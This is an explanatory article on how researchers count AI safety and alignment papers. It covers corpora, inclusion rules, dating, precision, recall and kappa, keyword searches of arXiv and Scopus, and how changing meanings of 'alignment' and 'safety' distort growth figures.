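# Counting AI Safety and Alignment Papers: Methods, Results and Sources of Error

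## What a count of AI safety papers consists of

Bibliometrics measures research using publication data such as titles, abstracts, authors, dates and citations. Several groups have applied it to AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and to AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. People most often quote the share of all papers in a given collection and year that are about AI safety.

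Published estimates of the share of AI research that concerns safety range from less than 1% to about 12%. The lowest comes from Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives about 2%. A count that used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large conferences gives a little over 8% for 2026. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched conference papers for keywords and found a share of about 12% for 2025.

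Different counts of AI safety papers can all be correct because they measure different things. Anyone who counts these papers has to choose five things: the corpus (the full set of papers examined), the inclusion rule (what qualifies a paper as AI safety), the unit to count, the date assigned to each paper, and, for a share, the total to divide by. Changing any of these choices can change the result, sometimes severalfold.

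### The corpus

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free online repository of preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Authors propose a subject category for each paper, and arXiv's editors revise it where they see fit. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* has a category for robotics but none for AI safety, so a count of safety papers can't start from an arXiv label as a count of robotics papers can. The category for artificial intelligence, cs.AI, excludes vision, robotics, machine learning and language processing, which have their own categories. Machine learning (cs.LG) explicitly includes robustness, explanation and fairness. Computer ethics and technology policy belong under cs.CY, and attacks on computer systems under cs.CR. A paper about tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions could reasonably fit three or four of these categories. AI safety also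 has no authoritative journal, as ETO points out.

Conferences offer a more clearly defined corpus. In machine learning they fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences, since reviewers judge full papers and acceptance amounts to publication. The three that matter most for safety counts are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). For *Whose Safety?*, a study of ten conferences, Silva (2026) collected 5,286 papers from the main track of NeurIPS in 2025, 3,330 from ICML and 3,703 from ICLR. A researcher using lists like these knows exactly what the corpus contains, but misses work that appears only elsewhere. Silva's corpus has no workshop papers, journal articles, preprints or company reports, and leaves out the separate conference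 tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

Researchers who want to cover all of science use bibliographic indexes. Borrego and Urbano (2025) recount the history of these indexes in *OpenAlex*. Web of Science descends from the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield created in 1963 with 613 journals. The publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in 2004 with wider journal coverage, particularly in the social sciences and in languages other than English. Both require a subscription. Google Scholar, also from 2004, is free and far broader because it indexes whatever academic documents its software finds on the web, with less control over their quality. A nonprofit organisation launched OpenAlex in 2022, and anyone can download it. The project's own description, *OpenAlex* (2022), lists arXiv among its sources. The index held about 209 million works in 2022 and 271.3 million in November 2025.

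Missing abstracts are the main problem with using OpenAlex to count AI safety papers. About 40% of its records have no abstract, and the share varies by publisher. Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE, among others, deposited no abstracts in 2023 and 2024 with Crossref, the registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. Without an abstract, a search or a classifier (a program that sorts papers into classes from their text) can use only the title, so it will probably miss more safety papers from those publishers than from arXiv. OpenAlex's total also includes items that aren't research papers. Borrego and Urbano found 1,751 records with "new editor in chief" in the title, 74% of them filed as articles.

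According to ETO's *Documentation*, its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, covers only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language records hard to obtain. No index covers research that companies or armed forces do not release.

### The inclusion rule

The rule for deciding which papers count may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a question put to a language model, or a person's judgment. Each depends on some idea of what AI safety is, and two ideas are the most common.

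In the broad sense, AI safety is research on making any deployed AI system do what it is meant to do without harmful side effects. ETO's definition, which it says is deliberately broad, includes work on robustness (whether a system still performs on unusual or hostile inputs), on explaining a system's outputs and on unwanted bias. In the narrow sense, AI safety is the prevention of misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Silva adopted this meaning because the safety policies of the leading AI companies are based on it, and described the choice of definitions as the study's main design decision. A paper showing that a few stickers on a stop sign make an image classifier read it as a speed limit is safety research by ETO's definition. Silva's rules put it in a separate class, reliability, although an attack on a chatbot would count as safety.

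The choice of classification rule can change a count substantially. Silva compared labels with an earlier classification of overlapping conferences, Roytburg (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Of the 1,882 papers labelled safety in the earlier study, only 27% counted as safety under Silva's narrower rule, while 31% counted as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies mostly agreed on ethics papers. Roytburg describes safety research narrowly, as centred on scaled intelligence, deceptive or scheming behaviour and existential risk, but by Silva's account the rule the study applied also included robustness, uncertainty and verification. A study's introduction may therefore not show what its count covers unless it is read alongside the rule.

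Neither meaning is the true one. Toner and Acharya called AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all", and that seems fair.

### The unit, the date and the total

The unit counted is usually the paper, but one paper can have several records, such as a preprint, a revised preprint, a conference version, and copies of each in different indexes. ETO's figures come from its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million articles. The corpus's *Documentation* describes how ETO deduplicates, or merges, these records before counting. Toner and Acharya used a larger unit, the cluster, which is a group of papers linked by citations. They kept or rejected each cluster whole, so their total includes some papers they would not call safety research and omits some safety papers in the clusters they rejected.

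When the Almanac counts articles by country, it counts each one once for every country where it has an author. An article with one author in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the United States and one to Japan. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one for 2019 to 2024. Adding the two figures would count every article with authors from both countries twice.

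The count for each year depends on how papers are dated. When its sources disagree about a paper's year, ETO takes the earliest. A conference count uses the year of the conference. A paper posted on arXiv in October 2023 and presented at ICLR in May 2024 therefore falls in 2023 under one convention and 2024 under the other. In a field whose output doubled every year, dating every paper a year earlier would double each year's count.

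The share of safety papers also depends on the total number of AI papers, which has been growing very fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five did not meet in 2014. When the total grows this fast, a steep rise in safety papers can produce a modest rise in their share. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, while the share rose from about 9% to about 12%.

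The same number of safety papers is a larger share of a smaller total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from selected companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 university papers (14%) as safety and reliability work. Most of the gap between the 20% for companies and Toner and Acharya's figure of under 1% could come from the different totals and the inclusion of reliability, so the gap doesn't show that companies are twenty times as devoted to safety as the field at large.

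### Measuring a method's errors

Even with all five choices fixed, a method makes mistakes, which a few standard measures describe. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers, of which 50 are about AI safety by the study's definition. A method marks 60 papers as safety papers, and 40 of them are among those 50.

| | Marked as safety | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really on safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
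| Not on safety | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of marked papers that really are on safety: 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of the real safety papers that the method finds: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the pair:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

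The method reports a share of 6% when the true share is 5%. In general, the reported count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so missed papers lower the count and wrongly included papers raise it. If precision and recall were both 50%, the count would be exactly right even though half the papers on the list were not about AI safety, so an accurate count is weak evidence that the list is accurate.

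Precision also depends on how rare safety papers are, so a figure measured on one set of papers does not apply to a set where they are rarer. If a corpus from an earlier year has 10 safety papers in 1,000, and the same method still finds 80% of them and wrongly marks about 2% of the other papers, it will mark 8 papers correctly and about 21 incorrectly. Precision drops to 28%, and the reported share is 2.9% instead of 1%. The true share rose fivefold between the two years, but the reported share only roughly doubled.

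To find out which papers are "really" on safety, somebody has to read them, and readers disagree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of papers on which two raters give the same label. When safety papers are rare, raw agreement flatters everyone. In the corpus with 50 safety papers, a rater who marked nothing at all would agree with the truth on 950 papers, or 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

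κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each used the labels at their usual rates but assigned them at random. For the rater who marks nothing, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. For the method in the table, observed agreement with the truth is 97%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.06 for "safety" plus 0.95 × 0.94 for "not safety", or 89.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.71. Two readers who each mark 50 of the 1,000 papers, with only 10 in common, agree on 92% of the corpus but have a kappa of 0.16.

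The same thing happens when the common label is "yes". Silva had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was at least a co-equal aim of each paper that had passed a first screening. They agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, which is moderate on the usual scale, because 77% of the papers were labelled "yes" and much of the agreement would have occurred by chance. Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one label is much more common. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79 on the same data. It is best to see both figures, along with how common each label was.

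Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of articles each group labelled as AI safety. When ETO had a second group of researchers label 256 articles as AI safety or not, their labels matched the first group's 75% of the time. That would give a kappa of 0.5 if both groups had said yes to half the articles, but 0.22 if they had said yes to a fifth. The two groups used the same written definition and still disagreed on a quarter of the articles, so a difference of a few points between two classifiers is weak evidence that one is better.

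### What people use the counts for

One use of these counts is to trace the field's history. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that existing surveys lacked a quantitative look at the field, so they provided one in *AI safety*, which dated a significant increase in research to 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which reviewed a different selection of papers, reports growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning. The two dates are close enough that the choice of papers probably explains the difference.

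The more contentious use of these counts is to argue that society neglects safety. The news outlet Semafor reported an earlier ETO estimate, also 2%, as a sign that there is more talk about safety than hard data, and argued that legislators would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. The article also included the counterargument that 30,000 safety papers in about five years is a lot for such a young technology. A count cannot settle that dispute because neither side has a standard for how much safety research would be enough. The 2% also rests on a broad definition of safety, so the work relevant to someone worried mainly about loss of control is a smaller share.

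Counts also show gaps in the field. Juric and colleagues reported a severe lack of research into concrete AI policies. Among some 18,000 papers from 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and argued that researchers overlook the loss of skills and the addiction that chatbots may cause. Silva found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. The study's narrow definition of safety puts most work on social bias in the ethics class, which partly explains this result, as Silva acknowledges. The study therefore also recorded the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, whatever its class.

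Governments and analysts also use these counts to compare countries. The Almanac now covers work through 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and attributes 21% of AI safety articles to authors at American organisations and 12% to authors at Chinese ones. ETO advises against using such figures to judge which country is ahead, because Chinese-language papers and unpublished work are missing. ETO's *Documentation* for an add-on to OpenAlex describes AI safety tags that anyone can attach to that index's records, so ETO's definition and its classifier's mistakes can carry over into other researchers' studies.

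## Keyword searches of arXiv and the citation indexes

A keyword search counts a paper as AI safety if certain words appear in its record. This is the simplest inclusion rule, and researchers with more elaborate methods often run a keyword search first to cut a large corpus to a manageable size.

### How a search works

arXiv makes a good example because its search is free. People can use a web form, and programs can send queries to an interface that returns the number of matching papers and a record of each. This query finds papers in the machine learning category whose abstracts contain either of two phrases:

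```
(abs:"AI safety" OR abs:"AI alignment") AND cat:cs.LG
```

The prefix before each colon names the field to search. Here "abs" means the abstract and "cat" the subject category. Other prefixes cover the title, authors, journal reference, report number and authors' comments, and "all" covers every field. None of these fields contains the paper's full text, so a paper that discusses safety only in its last section won't match.

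The words in capitals are Boolean operators. OR widens a search, AND narrows it, and ANDNOT removes papers that contain a given term. As Open Education Alberta's *Searching Preprint Servers* explains, the web form joins separate rows with AND by default, so someone who types "AI safety" in one row and "AI alignment" in the next gets only the papers that contain both.

A search for the phrase "AI safety" in quotation marks misses an abstract about "the safety of AI systems". Without the quotation marks, arXiv searches for the two words separately and also returns a paper on using AI to improve road safety. Searching by word stem involves a similar trade-off. arXiv's older web search automatically matched "superconductors" with "superconducting", and in Scopus a researcher can enter align* to find "align", "aligned" and "alignment". But that stem also matches papers on protein sequence alignment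 and any abstract whose results "align with" earlier work.

To count papers by year, a researcher adds a date limit. arXiv stores the dates of a paper's first submission and latest revision, and a search can use either, according to the documentation of a software package from rOpenSci, which publishes tools for researchers. The submission date is the natural choice for a yearly count. However, arXiv's interface returns the latest version of each record unless the user requests an earlier one, according to notes on arXiv from Browserless (2026), a company that sells browser automation. If a 2019 paper's abstract was revised in 2024 to include the word "alignment", the search would therefore probably count it as an alignment paper from 2019.

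Results also include cross-listed papers. Each paper has one primary category, but authors can list it in others, and a search of cs.LG returns every paper listed there. A single search counts each paper once, but adding up separate searches of cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CY would count some papers two or three times. arXiv's interface has no setting that separates cross-listed papers from the rest, so anyone who wants only primary listings has to download the records and filter them.

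Searching arXiv's comments field for a conference's name can find papers the conference didn't accept. Browserless got 2,254 results for "NeurIPS 2024" there, but authors write that phrase when they submit a paper or get a rejection as well as when they get an acceptance. A result of zero can also be wrong. Before arXiv replaced the software behind its interface in November 2025, an invalid query sometimes returned zero results with no warning, according to the announcement (Maltzan, 2025). An older automated count that found no papers on a topic may therefore have had a typing mistake in its query.

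The last step is to read a sample of the results and see how many are relevant. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 45 of 50 papers are relevant, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Reading is necessary because a paper can contain the search phrase without being about the subject. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from 576 papers that cite one of four works on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, and kept 94. It kept so few partly because time was limited and partly because many papers used the term only in passing.

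### A separate query for each subfield

In 2020, Juric and colleagues used a method that later keyword counts of AI safety papers followed. They divided the field into subfields such as interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people), safe exploration and reward hacking, and wrote a query for each, plus a general one for "AI safety" or "safe AI". They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, a share they called purity, then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar. The data, retrieved on 26 January 2020, cover papers from 1985 to 2019.

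Interpretability contributed more than any other subfield to the growth from 2015. The number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and faster since 2010, while almost no papers on AI policy appeared until 2018. The number of papers on reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop a system that is running) stayed small. Juric and colleagues suggested that some organisations' decisions not to publish might partly explain this.

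They printed every query in an appendix, which makes it possible to test them. Three of them are:

| Subfield | Query |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" |
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" |

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The query for adversarial examples includes no terms for AI or safety, so it finds every paper that uses the phrase, including those that use such inputs only to train a more accurate classifier. It misses papers that use only the term "adversarial attacks". Nearly all its results are probably about adversarial examples, so a checker could reasonably judge the search precise. But counting them all as AI safety papers requires treating the whole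 subfield as part of AI safety.

The value alignment query has the opposite problem. It matches a paper only if the word "ethics" appears somewhere in the record, and engineers who work on alignment often have no reason to use that word. Juric and colleagues themselves named three papers as the most interesting current work on value alignment: *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and *AI safety via debate*. None of these titles contains any term from the query. The general query would catch the third, but the other two could be counted only if search terms appeared elsewhere in their records.

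Dropping "ethics" can lower precision, though. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched Scopus without it. They looked for "value align*", "alignment problem*", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference*" together with a term for AI, and restricted the results to computer science. They also excluded papers that mention genomes or protein sequences, because biologists align those. The search returned 535 papers in November 2023. Of these, 162 passed a check of the title and abstract, and 90 passed a check of the full text. The second check also required a paper to define value alignment in some way, so 162 is the better guide to relevance, and implies a precision of about 30%. Juric and colleagues could hardly have reached 90% purity with a similar query.

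The interpretability query matters most, because interpretability drove the growth. It matches any paper that mentions artificial intelligence and calls its model interpretable, whatever the model is for. Many of the matching papers appear to be ordinary applied machine learning. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and common keywords included classification (2,089 papers), forecasting (1,289) and fuzzy systems (929), an older approach to reasoning with imprecise categories. Juric and colleagues classed interpretability as part of monitoring and control, and people may need to understand a system to keep it safe, but an interpretable sales forecast is probably meant for customers who want explanations. The rise from 2015 is good evidence that explainable machine learning grew, but weaker evidence that safety research did.

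The 90% figure also applies only to Scopus, where the queries were tuned. The same queries probably returned more irrelevant papers on Google Scholar, which has looser quality control.

### Why purity says nothing about recall

Purity is another name for precision. Suppose there are 1,000 papers on value alignment. One query returns 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, and another returns 1,000, 900 of them relevant. Both have a purity of 90%, but the first has found 9% of the literature and the second 90%. Sampling the results can't reveal this difference, because the missing papers aren't in the results.

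Tuning a query for purity also tends to lower its recall. The quickest way to remove irrelevant results is to require one more word, but each added word removes some relevant papers too. Juric and colleagues could not find a sufficiently pure query for verifiability, which concerns checking that a system meets its specification, so they left that subfield out, and their recall for it was zero. They listed underestimation and overestimation by the queries among the study's limitations. A search with 90% precision and 30% recall would produce a count one-third of the true number of papers.

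To measure a query's recall, researchers take a list of relevant papers from another source and count how many the query finds. Roytburg did this for the keyword filter in the study of safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. The filter had 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, drawn from surveys of each field. The test set had 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords caught 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 91%. This probably overstates the filter's recall, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The test included no papers on topics that those surveys overlook, which would be harder to catch.

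The filter also had a false positive rate of 41% for safety, meaning that it wrongly marked 41% of the papers not on safety. The keyword list helps explain this, since it includes "testing" and "validation", which machine learning researchers use for routine checks of any model. But the rate can't be that high for the whole corpus. At 41%, the safety keywords alone would have let through about 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers, whereas the safety and ethics keywords together let through only 1,970. Perhaps most of the false positives in the test were ethics papers that matched safety keywords.

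In all, the filter reduced 102,329 papers to 11,831. A language model then judged these by title and abstract and kept 6,442, or 54%. It kept 98% of the filtered papers from ICLR and 53% of those from NeurIPS. The two conferences publish similar research, so such a wide gap more likely comes from how Roytburg processed the records than from the papers.

Reviewers who look for papers by hand after a search usually find some that it missed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It draws on 112 studies from database searches and citation links, and on seven more, several of them influential, from a targeted search. Some of the seven used older terminology, and others were outside the databases. Seven is a minimum, since it includes only papers that somebody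 knew to look for. McKinlay and colleagues found a larger gap. Their searches and first screening produced 128 papers, and the reference lists of those papers led to 44 more, a quarter of the final 172.

### Two phrases in Scopus

A much narrower search gives an idea of how far recall can fall. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for just two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI". They found 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025, and 81.58% of them date from 2021 or later. The yearly figures are:

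| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1995–2017 | 24 |
| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025 (to 20 June) | 120 |

The number of matching papers fell slightly in 2022, nearly doubled in 2023 and more than doubled in 2024. The search can't distinguish growth in research from wider use of the phrase "AI safety" for research that was already going on.

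The 608 publications are probably nearly everything that Azmi and colleagues' search found. They describe the 608 as the most cited, which could mean that they left out others with fewer citations, but this seems unlikely because more than half of the 608 averaged less than one citation a year. Leaving out less-cited publications would have made recent growth look smaller, because new papers have had little time to collect citations.

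The search was narrow but still not very precise. Azmi and colleagues removed unrelated documents, but their list of the 20 most cited publications includes a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries. It also includes a paper on the Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI), which may have matched "safe AI" only because of its acronym. The 608 documents also include 15 conference reviews, three editorials and an erratum.

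Low recall distorts the count more than these stray papers do. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used 203 keywords to search Scopus for AI research of every kind and found 5,193,154 publications since 2000. Dividing 608 by that total gives a share of about 0.01%, compared with ETO's 2%. The number 608 is therefore useless as an estimate of how much safety research exists, and at most shows how often researchers use two phrases.

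A narrow search also distorts comparisons between countries and institutions, because it favours people who use its exact words. Azmi and colleagues credit the United States with 227 publications and China with 49, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, based on a broad definition, the ratio is 1.7 to 1. Chinese researchers may do much work on robustness without calling it AI safety. Among institutions, the University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first place with 25 publications each, while Google and DeepMind have seven each. Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville is an author of 25 publications in the collection, so he alone may account for the university's rank.

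### A broad search followed by reading

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh took the opposite approach in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched broadly in Web of Science and Scopus and then read what they found. Their search covered titles, abstracts and authors' keywords, and had three parts:

```
(AI terms) AND (safe* OR robust* OR align*) AND (life-cycle terms)
```

The AI terms included "AI", "AGI", "frontier AI", "artificial intelligence" and several kinds of machine learning. The life-cycle terms referred to the design, deployment, operation or removal of a system, for example "framework", "train*", "online" and "delet*". Requiring a life-cycle term can't have excluded many papers, because the terms also included "model*" and "system", and nearly every machine learning abstract contains one of the two.

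The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers after deduplication. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, partly to catch important preprints that the indexes lack. They screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were too specific to one application. They kept 383, or 14%.

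The published search terms should have returned far more than 2,666 papers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* lists 772,250 publications in Scopus for "machine learning" alone, and robustness is a very common topic in that literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh probably applied a further limit that they did not publish, and nobody can reproduce the count without it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's yearly totals rise from 2016, though the 2023 total is incomplete because the search ended before the year did. The largest subject group covers noise and outliers in data, and the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than work on existential risk. Their search favours that conclusion because the term robust* brings in a great deal of work on noisy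 data, and because the two indexes leave out most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They acknowledge the gaps in the indexes, and their screening partly corrects for the search term, since a robustness paper had to give safety as a reason for the work. The conclusion is well supported for peer-reviewed research but much less so for the field as a whole.

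### What keyword counts do well

Counting keyword matches takes less work than building a classifier, which requires labelled examples, or conducting a review like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, which requires people to read thousands of abstracts. arXiv's interface shows the total number of matches with the first page of results, so a researcher can plot a phrase's yearly count over ten years with ten short queries and no downloads.

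Keyword searches are also easy to repeat if researchers publish everything that affects the result. McKinlay and colleagues set a good example. For their main search, they published the full query (including excluded terms and limits on subject and language), the date they ran it, and the number of papers left after each round of screening. Someone who reruns the search may get a slightly different number, because indexes keep adding older papers, but can see exactly what has changed.

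The greatest advantage of keyword searches is that readers can always trace a paper's exclusion to a word that is or isn't in its record. With a trained classifier, there may be no stated reason. Anyone with Scopus access who thinks Juric and colleagues should not have required "ethics" can delete the word and count again.

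## How changes in the meaning of "alignment" and "safety" distort counts

The same query, run for every year from 2005 to 2025, can count different things in different years because authors change how they use words. This keyword drift can happen when a word gains new senses, when authors adopt new words for work they were already doing, or when researchers relabel their work because a label has become attractive.

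### What drift does to a growth rate

Hits are the papers a search returns. As with any method of counting, they depend on recall and precision:

hits = true papers × recall ÷ precision

If recall and precision are the same in two years, they cancel out when a researcher compares those years. A search with perfect precision that always misses 70% of safety papers gives a count that is far too low, but its growth rate is still right. Drift spoils the growth rate because it changes recall, precision or both:

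growth in hits = growth in true papers × (later recall ÷ earlier recall) × (earlier precision ÷ later precision)

Suppose the true number of papers rises from 100 to 400. The growth in hits then depends on which error rates change:

| | True papers | Recall | Precision | Hits | Growth in hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 89 | |
| Later year, both rates fall | 400 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 533 | 6 times |
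| Later year, only recall falls | 400 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 178 | 2 times |
| Later year, only precision falls | 400 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,067 | 12 times |

When precision and recall both fall, the two errors partly offset each other, so the sixfold rise in hits looks believable even though the hits have gone from 80 safety papers and 9 others to 160 safety papers and 373 others. If the true number of safety papers had stayed at 100, the same fall in both rates would still have raised hits by half, from 89 to 133.

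When a word gains new senses, searches for it usually lose precision, which inflates measured growth. When researchers give old work a new name, searches for the old name lose recall, which hides growth, and searches for the new name gain recall. Relabelling work as safety research adds papers to the count even though their content hasn't changed, and whether including them is an error depends on the definition of safety.

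### "Alignment"

In most of computing, alignment means matching the parts of one thing to the parts of another. Biologists align DNA and protein sequences, as in *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool* (1990). *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) defines word alignment as matching the words in a sentence to those in its translation, and covers work from the 1990s to the early 2020s. Vision researchers align images or the features of a face, as in *One Millisecond Face Alignment with an Ensemble of Regression Trees* (2014). Database researchers use "entity alignment" to mean finding records in different databases that describe the same person or place, as in *Bootstrapping Entity Alignment with Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2018).

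Authors still use the word in all these ways, so a search for "alignment" alone returns many unrelated papers every year. These papers can make growth in AI alignment research look smaller than it is. Suppose 500 papers a year use the older senses, while papers on aligning AI with human values rise from 10 to 500. The number of hits only doubles, from 510 to 1,000, although the research has grown fiftyfold, and precision rises from 2% to 50%. Silva gave this ambiguity as a reason for using a language model instead of keywords.

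Searching for longer phrases avoids most of the older senses of "alignment". In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined the "value alignment problem" as a game in which a robot has to help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. For some years, a search for "value alignment" or "AI alignment" would have found mostly work of this kind.

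The word "alignment" then took on a further sense with chat models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) trained models on people's choices between alternative outputs, and its abstract doesn't use the word. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) applied much the same technique, but its abstract described this as aligning models with what users intend. A search for "align*" would find the second paper and miss the first.

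By 2023 "alignment" had so many meanings that *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compared it to an empty signifier, a term in political theory for a word with no fixed referent that different groups fill with their own meanings. The paper found that some authors used "alignment" to mean matching AI to people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, expectations or goals, and others used it to mean avoiding suffering or reducing existential risk.

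Much of the data that researchers collect for alignment concerns usefulness. Kirk and colleagues describe projects that asked people which summary of a text was best, rating guidelines that favoured the present tense, and others that favoured answers requiring less reading. A paper on training a model to write better summaries belongs in the count if alignment means getting systems to do what people intend, but probably doesn't if it means preventing misaligned behaviour in highly capable systems. A search that is precise under the first definition can therefore lose most of its precision under the second.

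### "Safety"

Engineers used the word "safety" long before AI researchers did. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes as its baseline the definition most common in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic control systems and for cars are based on this idea. Some AI research fits the definition well, including *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) and much of the work in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the safe or constrained version limits what the system may do while it learns, for example to keep a robot from damaging itself.

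In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Roytburg, it turned philosophical worries about very powerful AI into a technical agenda of five problems:

- negative side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success
- scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't fully check
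- safe exploration
- robustness to distributional shift, which means working reliably on data unlike the training data

Safe exploration and distributional shift were already active topics under other headings when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed them as safety problems in 2016. Safe exploration overlapped with safe reinforcement learning, and many researchers studied distributional shift simply to make models more accurate. After 2016, they could cite a well-known paper as a reason to describe the same work as AI safety.

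With chat models, "safety" came to cover harmful content and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) is an early example of this use. "Harmful", "attacks" and "jailbreak" are now among the most common terms for harm in the abstracts that Silva classed as safety. Other authors use the word mainly for catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons or people losing control of AI.

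Fearnley and Habli call this history concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In their account, "safety" has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They attribute this partly to the technology, because a chatbot can cause harms that a braking system can't. If they are right, some of the growth in safety papers comes from research on new problems rather than from a change in vocabulary.

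Some uses of "safety" have also narrowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people, focuses on general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes self-driving cars and policy research. A count based on this scope would leave out a 2017 paper on self-driving cars, even though it is a clear example of safety research under the engineering definition.

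People have argued about who decides what counts as AI safety. In a 2023 study that Silva summarises, Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community with shared commitments about catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. Lazar and Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* the same year. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points to a US executive order that used "safety" for issues ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity.

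Companies influence the definition too. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyse public documents from leading generative AI companies and argue that the way these companies talk about safety strengthens their legitimacy and makes it seem normal to treat safety as experimental. The companies' usage can enter the counts directly through definitions that follow company policies, such as Silva's.

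### New names for old work

Before most researchers spoke of AI alignment, a few wrote about related questions in other terms, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners", systems that would work out what people value from evidence instead of pursuing a fixed reward. Many people would now call this paper alignment research, but its abstract contains neither "alignment" nor "safety". Names for specific problems have also changed. Researchers now use "specification gaming" for much of what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called reward hacking, and some older papers use "wireheading" for when a system tampers with its own reward signal.

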